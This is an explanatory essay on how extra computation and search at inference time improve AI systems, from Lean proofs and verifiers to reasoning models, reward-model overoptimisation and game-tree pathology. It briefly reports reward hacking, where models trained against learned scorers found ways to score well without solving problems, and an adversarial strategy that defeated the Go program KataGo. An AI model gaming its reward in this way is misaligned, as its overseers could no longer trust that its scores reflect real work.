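The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, which shows how much an exact checker can handle. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it the next day. A person reading one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 12 years to finish it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages.

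Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued from the proof that its methods should generalise to anything that can be definitively tested, including the improvement of AI itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The argument is plausible for tasks with fast, exact checks, but it assumes that the methods worked because of such checks. AlphaProof's results suggest that a check may not be enough. Its combinatorics proofs were as easy to verify as its number theory proofs, yet after 500 TPU-days per problem it had solved only 20.3% of the Olympiad combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory.

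## How much does extra compute at the time of use add to language models?

Unlike a theorem prover, a language model answering an ordinary question usually has no exact checker, so how much it gains from extra computation depends heavily on how well the system can identify a correct answer. Until 2024, researchers mostly added search by sampling many answers from a finished model and choosing among them. Since then, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering.

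### Choosing among a hundred answers

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) tested external search on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The researchers collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, often failed after training on them. The researchers extended the trend across model sizes and estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, about 57,000 times as many, to solve 80%.

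They added a verifier instead:

1. They trained a model, the generator, on the written solutions to the training problems.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels.
4. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest verifier score.

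With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model, which gave a single answer. The researchers equate this with making the model 30 times larger. But if computation is proportional to parameter count, having the smaller model write 100 solutions and a verifier of the same size read them takes about seven times as much computation as one answer from the larger model.

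A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The researchers suspect that the verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Finding a right answer and recognising it

Brown and colleagues showed how much a weak verifier can limit the gains from repeated sampling. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. At least one answer was right on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts and on 98.4% with 10,000. But when the system had to choose its final answer by majority vote or with a learned verifier, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Both methods stopped improving after roughly a hundred samples.

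When a program can run tests, more attempts lead directly to more solved problems. The same researchers compared three models on a set of real software issues, giving each the same tools.

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Five attempts by the cheapest model solved more issues than one attempt by either of the others, for less than a third of the cost. However, an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

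### Dividing a fixed budget

A system can also use its computation differently on easy and hard problems. Snell, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition mathematics problems. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model was right.

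One study compared two ways to use a fixed amount of extra compute. In one, the model writes solutions independently and a learned verifier scores them, either at the end or after each step. In the other, a model trained to correct mistakes writes each new solution based on its earlier attempts. On easy problems, repeatedly revising a single solution worked best, presumably because the first attempt was usually close. Harder problems benefited from a mix of revisions and fresh starts. On the hardest problems, none of the methods that searched against the verifier made much progress.

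Matching the method to the difficulty gave better results than best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 samples instead of 256. This figure excludes the 2,048 samples used to estimate the difficulty, eight times the largest search budget in the comparison.

The researchers also compared the smaller model, using extra computation on each problem, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The smaller model with search often did better on easy and intermediate problems, but the larger model did better on the hardest. The comparison also depends on how much a developer expects people to use the model. Both search and a larger model require more computation for every answer, and search had the greatest advantage when total use was small compared with training.

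*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extended the method by choosing the search to suit each combination of model, verifier and problem difficulty. A model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on two mathematics tests. These results cover only mathematics problems with short answers that are easy to compare.

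### Models trained to reason at length

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, improved on its predecessor by much more than voting had. The table shows scores on AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions.

| Test | GPT-4o, one answer | GPT-4o, vote of 64 | o1, one answer | o1, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |
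| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On AIME, voting raised GPT-4o's score by 4 percentage points, while o1 scored 65 points higher with a single answer. Testing GPT-4o only with voting would have given no hint of such an improvement, though o1 also had different weights.

External search still helped o1 on some tests. Its AIME score rose to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. In the programming contest, a version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 selected programs per problem, compared with an average of 156 when the 50 were chosen at random. OpenAI reports that it scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection beforehand. In that case, the contest's grader identified the best of the 10,000.

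DeepSeek-AI's experimental model R1-Zero learned only from exact checks, without human examples of reasoning. During training, its AIME score with a single answer rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Its average response grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not directly favour length.

For the first 8,200 of its 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per answer. The researchers then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and response length jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to the new limit.

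DeepSeek-AI also tried more direct imitations of AlphaGo and abandoned them early in development. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. Models that score each step failed because general reasoning doesn't divide clearly into steps, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned scorer also led to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without solving the problem. Monte Carlo tree search failed partly because the value model meant to guide it was hard to train, so the system couldn't improve itself through repeated search as AlphaZero had.

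These failures seem to conflict with the success of step-scoring verifiers in mathematics. The difference may be that Snell and colleagues searched against a fixed verifier with at most a few hundred samples per problem, whereas reinforcement learning gives a model millions of chances to find a verifier's mistakes. AlphaProof used tree search successfully during training, but Lean checked each step. DeepSeek-AI's experience is evidence that tree search over ordinary text is difficult, but it doesn't show that the method can't work.

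### Is long reasoning a form of search?

Some written reasoning looks like search. In one published example, R1-Zero starts to solve an equation by squaring both sides, stops with the word "wait", and re-examines its steps from the beginning. During training, its use of "wait" in such passages suddenly increased.

Such phrases may only be a habit of style, so experiments that interfere with the reasoning are more informative. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' reasoning partway through and found that the models were mostly robust to the changes, though the changes significantly affected how efficiently they reasoned. This fits the idea that the models can notice bad reasoning and recover from it.

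*o1: a technical primer* describes this as implicit search, with no explicit search algorithm. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of o1's successor, o3, but had no access to its design. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) speculated that o3 did something closer to AlphaZero's tree search, guided by a separate evaluator model.

Its figures show that, in one test of 100 puzzles, the preview used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases. The extra computation therefore went into more attempts of the same average length. This looks like repeated sampling, though the token counts don't show what happened within each attempt.

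The analogy with AlphaGo has limits. AlphaGo Zero uses stored values and visit counts to choose where to search next. A language model's only record of its search is its own text, and it may not return to the most promising alternative it has dropped.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance, but it tried more new combinations that failed, without finding more that worked. The researchers suggest that the model may explore less effectively than humans or o1.

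Written reasoning also helps when the model compares no alternatives. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 to give only the final answer to word problems instead of a full solution, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The full solutions were short sequences of arithmetic with no backtracking. They helped because the model could calculate one quantity, write it down and use it in the next step. The difference between a model with and without written reasoning therefore includes the effects of both search and step-by-step calculation, and may overstate what search alone contributes.

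### Does training add ability or make it reliable?

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to find answers it could already produce, which would mean the improvement was latent in the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The trained versions solved more problems in one attempt, but when each model had many attempts, the base models caught up and eventually solved more.

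For example, suppose a base model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 0.5%. Training could raise its success rate on A to 95% but lower its rate on B to zero, because correct solutions to B almost never came up during training and the model learned to favor the approaches that worked for A.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average chance of success | Trained model, average chance of success |
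|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 48% |
| 10 | 47% | 50% |
| 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% |

Cobbe and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2021, when they used ordinary training on written solutions instead of reinforcement learning. As they repeated the training data, accuracy with one guess kept rising, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses soon peaked and then fell sharply. The model had become overconfident, and its solutions had become less varied.

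One objection is that allowing thousands of attempts also gives a weak model many chances to guess the answer. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a sample of mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. The scoring checked only final answers, so some of the correct ones may have been lucky guesses after bad reasoning.

Another objection is that the training in such comparisons was too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes much longer reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of problems that the base model failed at no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, and on some tasks where the base model was already strong, training didn't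 widen the range of problems the model could solve.

The two findings are compatible. Short training on familiar problems may mostly make existing solutions more likely, while longer training on varied tasks can build solutions that the base model would practically never produce. This distinction matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. An improvement that only makes each step more reliable can therefore look like a new ability on the whole task.

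### The same model with more and less computation

The cleanest measurements keep the model's weights fixed. Stambler (*P(Yes)*, 2026) added search to models that answer multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, without letting them write out any reasoning. In a seating puzzle, for example, a search program proposes a complete arrangement, asks the model whether it is correct, and scores the arrangement by the probability the model gives to "Yes". The program then changes one or more seats and keeps the arrangement with the highest score.

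This search raised the number of logic puzzles that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, solved completely from 2 to 30 out of 128. The larger search evaluated about 217 arrangements per puzzle and took 1.8 seconds. On 51 of the smaller puzzles, Stambler could score every possible arrangement, and the one the model scored highest was correct in 21. Even a perfect search with this evaluator would have failed on the other 30. On a new set of short forms, search raised the share filled in correctly only slightly, from 45.6% to 50%.

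Reasoning models now often have settings that change how much they write. The Decoder reports results for the released version of o3 at two of these settings, which the table compares with other paired measurements.

| Model and test | Less computation | More computation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (6B), word problems | Answer only: 5.2% | Written steps: 20.6% | Cobbe and colleagues |
| o1, AIME | One answer: 74% | Best-scoring of 1,000: 93% | OpenAI |
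| o3 preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 6 samples: 75.7% | 1,024 samples: 87.5% | ARC Prize |
| Released o3, ARC-AGI-1 | Low effort: 41% | Medium effort: 53% | The Decoder |
| Qwen3.8-27B, logic puzzles | Little search: 1.6% | More search: 23.4% | Stambler |

Only the GPT-3 comparison involves different weights, because the researchers trained its two versions separately from the same base model. The o3 preview gained about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the cost per puzzle rose from about $26 to $4,560 at the prices ARC Prize used. The preview's 75.7% and the released o3's 41% came from different models, so the difference isn't a gain from search, even though both settings were called "low". ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* describes the preview as using close to the maximum resources on the benchmark.

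Another way to measure how much written reasoning helps is to forbid it and estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He estimated that the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and had doubled roughly every nine months as new models came out. He used a model's estimates of how long the problems take people. Agents can have time horizons of hours, but these are usually measured on software tasks with tools, so the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure the gain from reasoning.

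Baseline performance without written reasoning is also improving. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without writing when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. Later models may therefore need less written reasoning for some problems that now require a lot of it.

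### Agents and teams

An agent takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. It can use extra computation by working for longer or by making several independent attempts.

Zeng and colleagues tested agents on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. GLM-4.5 often stopped early even when allowed to continue. When the researchers told it to keep looking after its first answer, it more than doubled its searches and its accuracy rose from 19% to 27%. Pushing agents further eventually made them worse.

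Separate attempts had more potential. GLM-4.5 found the right answer at least once in 32 attempts for 67% of the questions, compared with 16% for a single attempt, but the difficulty was again choosing the right answer. Zeng and colleagues reached 54% on BrowseComp with longer runs, parallel attempts and another copy of the model checking the answers.

By July 2026, commercial products let users choose how much compute a model used on a task. According to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with five or six effort settings. The Ultra setting divides work among four subagents. Raschka had no benchmark results for Ultra but expected them to be similar to those for Max, a single-agent setting with a similar level of effort. If so, using subagents mainly saves time. They improve the result only if they explore different approaches,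 check one another's work or handle more material than one agent could.

Long runs aren't by themselves evidence of a large search gain. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why AI systems are using more computation. They may use more on the same task, or they may be doing larger tasks. Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job for which a person would charge $100, and a later agent spends $200 on a job for which a person would charge $10,000. The later agent spends 100 times as much, but each spends 2% of the human cost. The later agent spends more because its job is larger. To measure the search gain, a tester has to keep the task fixed and vary the budget.

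METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, notes that performance may keep improving with spending even at high budgets, in which case a score at one fixed budget is a poor summary (METR, 2026). It also sees some reason to think that new models make the most difference at high spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. Better weights and more computation therefore reinforce each other, as AlphaGo's networks and search did.

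### Gains beyond the training range

A model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens might do better with a million, or it might lose focus, repeat itself and make no further progress. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of the research organisation Forethought calls continued improvement beyond the training range "compute extrapolation", and distinguishes it from test-time scaling that works only up to the amount of computation the model was trained to use.

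He measures it from a baseline *N*, chosen so that 99% of the training computation went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. Using the single largest task instead would make the baseline depend on rare exceptions. For example, one task could use 10,000 times as much computation as all the others and teach the model very little about working at that scale.

Two numbers describe what happens beyond *N*. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops improving. The slope compares the actual gain with the gain that the earlier trend would predict. If *f* is a curve fitted to performance below *N*, the slope at a larger amount of computation *C* is the number *p* for which

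performance at *C* = *f*(*N*) + *p* · [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)]

Suppose *N* is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50% there, and each tenfold increase up to that point added 10 percentage points. On that trend, it would score 60% at a million tokens. If it scores 55% instead, the slope is 0.5. If its score stops rising at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20.

Tillman believes that o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation. R1-Zero's training fits this view, since its performance jumped when the researchers let it practise with longer answers. A more direct test would take the weights from before the limit was raised and let them produce longer answers, because R1-Zero's weights were still changing when its performance jumped. GLM-4.5's decline when the researchers pushed it too far is also suggestive, but telling whether it had passed *N* would require knowing its developers' training budgets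 per task.

Repeated sampling avoids part of this difficulty because each attempt can stay at a familiar length, but it is limited by the verifier. Revision can also keep working beyond the lengths used in training. Snell and colleagues trained their revision model with at most four earlier answers in view, yet its accuracy kept improving over longer chains. The model saw only the four most recent answers at each step, so no step was much longer than those in training. An agent that summarises its progress and starts again from the summary could benefit in the same way.

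Tillman argues that developers began to master compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some domains. Tillman expects ceilings to be higher in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can more easily recognise partial progress, and to rise further with better management of long contexts and larger teams of agents. METR's observation about new models at high spending is consistent with this.

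Outsiders still have only indirect evidence, because developers rarely publish how much computation their models use per task in training. If a new model keeps improving at 10 million tokens, it may be extrapolating beyond the lengths it was trained on, or its developer may have trained it on tasks of that length. Tests with progressively larger token budgets, such as those run by the UK AI Security Institute, can show how far a model's performance rises, but not which explanation is right. A developer could find out by keeping the model's weights fixed and running it with 10 and 100 times the computation it used per task in training.

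## When does more search stop helping, or make results worse?

Some of the language models described above stopped improving with more search, and GLM-4.5 got worse. Search has similar limits in games and robotics. Most of these limits arise because the evaluator makes errors that more search can't correct, and sometimes more search increases the effect of those errors.

### Looking further ahead with a noisy evaluator

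Minimax search can amplify an evaluator's errors. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, in a large class of artificial games with a regular structure and independent evaluation errors, deeper search makes a program's choices increasingly random. This happens because all the available moves become more likely to receive the same value, which leaves the program to pick one by chance. The problem disappears only if the search reaches the end of the game.

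Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982) shows the same effect in a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1. The evaluator counts the 1s still on the board.

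Nau compared this with a second game that has the same moves and evaluator but sets up the board differently. Each move raises or lowers a position's strength by one, and the final square is a 1 if the total is positive. Positions close together in the game therefore tend to have similar prospects. The table covers decisions 14 moves from the end, where one choice wins and the other loses.

| Moves searched ahead | Correct choices in Pearl's game | Correct choices when nearby positions are similar |
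|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 88% |
| 4 | 58% | 92% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |
| 12 | 50% | 98% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, looking 12 moves ahead is no better than tossing a coin, but looking 13 moves ahead gives perfect play because the program can then work out the result exactly. The evaluator becomes more accurate near the end of the game. With a one-move search, it chooses correctly 95% of the time when three moves remain, compared with 60% when 14 remain. Greater accuracy at depth therefore prevents deeper search from making play worse only if it grows faster than minimax multiplies the errors.

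### Why chess mostly escapes

A single chess move usually changes little. A player who is a queen ahead will still be ahead after most replies, so chess is more like Nau's second game. Kaindl, in *Minimaxing* (1988), adds that a program searching every legal move spends most of its time on bad ones. Most of the positions it reaches are so one-sided that even a rough evaluator can identify the winning side. He cites tests of the chess program Belle in which each extra ply of search added about 250 Elo.

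Even in chess, a program can gain a lot from deeper search on average and still do worse in particular positions. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found situations where deeper search led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, the African board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* argues that any game both players can potentially win should contain some such situations. It describes a version of minimax that detects them and searches less deeply there, which improved its decisions.

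Monte Carlo tree search can have the same problem, even though it averages its evaluations. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested a common version of the method, without a learned policy, on artificial games. They controlled how often the alternatives to a winning move lost, and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. When every alternative lost, more search eventually worsened the program's choices in every setting they tried, but this almost never happened when half of them lost.

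Averaging can hide the difference between a good move and a bad one. Suppose each player always has two moves, and from a winning position only one of them keeps the win. Two moves into the game, all the positions that follow the right first move are winning for the first player, compared with half of those that follow the wrong one. After four moves the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and after six they are 69% and 66%. As a search that explores evenly goes deeper, most of the positions it averages are these later ones, so the averages for the two first moves converge even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

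In 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternative moves changed the predicted winner. But their artificial games don't reproduce how an evaluator's errors in neighbouring chess positions are related, and a policy like AlphaZero's makes the search explore unevenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether the problem occurs in real applications.

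### The highest score is often too high

Suppose an evaluator scores 100 equally good answers, with a random error in each score. The answer with the highest score is the one it overrated most. Even if the scores are right on average, the winner's score therefore tends to be too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse.

When the answers differ in quality, the highest-scoring one is usually better than average, but not by as much as its score suggests. If quality and error both follow normal distributions centred on zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

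*s* · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If the two variances are equal, an answer's expected quality is half its score. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8, both measured in standard deviations of quality. With 10,000 answers, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. More candidates still improve quality, but the gap between score and quality keeps growing.

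More search can lower quality if the evaluator gives a few mediocre answers top scores. This could happen if one answer in 1,000 is only average but always gets the top score, even if the evaluator scores all the others accurately.

| Answers sampled | Chance of including a misleading answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
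| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0 |

This evaluator would look excellent in a test with ten answers per question, and would be useless with 10,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar rise and fall in language models. A reward model is a learned verifier that predicts which answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to choose the best of *n* answers, and had the large model score the winners. As *n* grew, the large model's scores first rose and then fell. They followed the formula

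gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √[log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*]

Here α and β depend on the smaller reward model, and the logarithm is natural. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 per question. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

The decline is slow because *d* grows very slowly with the number of answers. If the peak came at 100 answers, the formula would still give three-quarters of the maximum gain at about 9,000, and the gain wouldn't disappear until about 5 million. A system can therefore go well past its best setting without an obvious collapse. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because quality would keep rising with them. Something more like the misleading answers in the table must also contribute.

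Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much difference the data makes. They proved, for a simplified model, that the gain from a reward model trained on *M* comparisons can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread in quality, *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and *K* limits how far selection can move the system from its usual answers. For best-of-*n*, *K* is *d*², or roughly log *n* − 1. A formula of this shape also fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and up to 300,000 comparisons.

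By this rule, the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of relevant training data, but the gain from comparing them grows much more slowly. For example, if all the data were relevant to every question, increasing it from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers also limits the gain. Suppose a model is right on 2% of attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts 200 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted answers are wrong. The table shows what happens if the system stops at the first accepted answer.

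| Maximum attempts | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| 100 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 67% | 33% | Almost never |

With a perfect verifier, 1,000 attempts would almost always succeed, but here the success rate can't go above 67%. If *p* is the model's success rate and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the limit is

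*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The limit falls quickly as problems get harder. With the same verifier, it is 96% for a problem the model solves on 20% of attempts, but only 17% for one it solves on 0.2%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, about 8% of the answers accepted on the first attempt would be wrong. On the 21st attempt, 70% of the newly accepted answers would be wrong, because the system would already have finished nearly all the easier problems. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the system should stop long before it runs out of computation.

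A second check helps only if it rejects some of the wrong answers that the first accepts. If each check independently accepted 1% of wrong answers, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and the limit in the original example would rise to 99.5%.

In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) tested how much repeated checking helps when models judge their own answers. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, wrote 128 answers to each mathematics, coding or puzzle problem. In the researchers' new method, the model scores the answers in random groups of four, repeats this with new groups, and averages each answer's scores. This improved accuracy by up to 7 percentage points over the best earlier method, but accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the share of problems for which the model had written at least one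 right answer.

To find out why, they measured the probability *q* that a model scores a particular wrong answer above a particular right one, and split it into two parts:

*q* = *q*² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second part measures inconsistency, which shrinks as the model averages more judgements. The first part remains if the model consistently prefers the wrong answer. For example, if a judge prefers the wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority vote of many independent judgements will almost always be correct, but if it prefers the wrong answer 70% of the time, the vote will almost always be incorrect. Buvanesh and colleagues estimated that, with enough computation, consistent preferences for the wrong answer would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining ranking errors.

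Better selection could still improve recent models' results substantially. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of AI agents, GPT-6 Astra's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts was 13.0 percentage points higher than its single-attempt success rate. For Claude Fable 5.1, the difference was 20.9 points. A system would need a perfect verifier to get all of that improvement.

Sometimes even an exhaustive search doesn't improve accuracy. Stambler had Qwen3.5-9B score every possible way to fill in each of 68 short forms. The highest-scoring version was right for six forms, the same number as without the search.

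### When every candidate leads to the same result

A selector can help only when some candidates succeed and others fail. If a model misreads a question in the same way every time, it may produce a hundred answers that differ in wording but are all wrong.

In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with Cosmos Policy, a model that controls a simulated robot. The model proposes actions, predicts what will happen next and estimates the value of the result. At each of 263 points in various tasks, they had it generate eight candidate action sequences. They tried each sequence twice, letting the robot follow it for 16 steps before the model resumed control as usual.

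In 82% of these situations, all eight candidates had the same outcome, success or failure, both times. Choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than choosing at random. Even a selector that used the recorded outcomes gained only an estimated 1.40 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to +3.40.

The candidates' actions varied just as much in situations where the outcomes were all the same as in those where the outcomes differed, so a developer can't judge the potential for search by how different the candidates look. The differences may not have mattered for the task, or the robot may have recovered from a poor choice once the model took over again. The results therefore don't show that all the candidates shared the same error, and they cover only one model in one simulator.

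### Blind spots in Go programs

Strong Go programs can keep making the same mistake through millions of training games. Researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman open-source program that learned through self-play with search. The opponent was weak in ordinary games, but it won most of its games against KataGo by drawing it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo responded too late to save the stones. People then learned to use the same strategy.

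More search made the attack succeed less often but didn't stop it entirely. KataGo's evaluator rated the ring as safe, so the search was unlikely to examine the long sequence of moves leading to its capture. Retraining on games of this kind protected KataGo against the original attack, but researchers trained new opponents that beat the retrained versions.

Self-play can correct a mistaken evaluation only if the mistake affects game results. When both sides share a blind spot, neither tries to exploit it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a related problem in games where researchers can compare a program's moves with perfect play. Errors in the program's policy and value estimates affect its search, and the program then trains on the search results. Additional training signals brought its choices substantially closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp, a game of taking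 squares from a grid, so ordinary self-play had left mistakes that the network could have learned to avoid.

### Judging a new domain

Someone considering search in a new domain can first check whether the candidates lead to different results. On tasks with known answers, they can compare the success rate of a single attempt with the chance that at least one of 10 or 100 attempts succeeds. If the two are nearly the same, a better selector won't help much, and the system needs new kinds of candidates.

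They also need to test the check on answers already known to be right or wrong, to measure how often it accepts each kind. The wrong answers should include some that the system found by searching for a high score, because ordinary mistakes may not reveal which kinds of wrong answers the check accepts.

Feedback must arrive quickly enough for the search to use it. A test that takes one second allows 86,400 rounds of trial and correction in a day, while a laboratory experiment that takes a week allows 52 in a year. Running many experiments at once increases the number of candidates tested in each round, but each new round must still wait for the previous results.

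Finally, the system must be able to undo a failed attempt or try it in an accurate simulation. A chess program can take back a move that loses its queen on an internal board, but a robot that drops a glass can't try again with the same glass. When steps are reversible and feedback is quick, a system can replace some lookahead by acting and then reconsidering. Luštrek found that shallow searches sometimes did better than deep ones at path-finding on maps from computer games, partly because the program ran the shallow searches more often as it moved.

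The table gives a rough assessment of five domains.

| Domain | Do candidates lead to different results? | Is there a reliable check? | How quick is the feedback? | Can a failed attempt be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Often, but less in some subjects | Yes, a proof checker | Usually seconds | Yes |
| Software | Often | As good as the tests | Seconds to hours | Yes, in a separate test copy |
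| Robot control | Rarely in the system Liu and colleagues tested | Often, once the task is finished | Quick in simulation, slower with a real robot | In simulation, but not always in reality |
| Drug development | Yes | Only partly, before human trials | Days to years | Not once a patient has taken the drug |
| Personal advice | Yes | Usually not | Days to years | Sometimes |

A domain that does well on all four questions is a good candidate for a large search gain, but a trial may not produce one. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance at several search budgets before deploying a system. The plot should show actual results or an independent check, because the score that the search optimizes can keep rising while the answers get worse.

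## Were these gains sudden?

A gain from search can be large without being sudden. AlphaGo was nearly 1,400 Elo points stronger than its policy network alone, but that is the difference between two versions of one program. To tell whether Go programs as a whole improved suddenly, we need to know how fast they were already improving.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to help forecast AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it is worth. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation:

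discontinuity = (new level − previous level) / earlier rate per year − years between the two levels

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100 years. The group estimates that nuclear weapons equaled about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, according to Discover.

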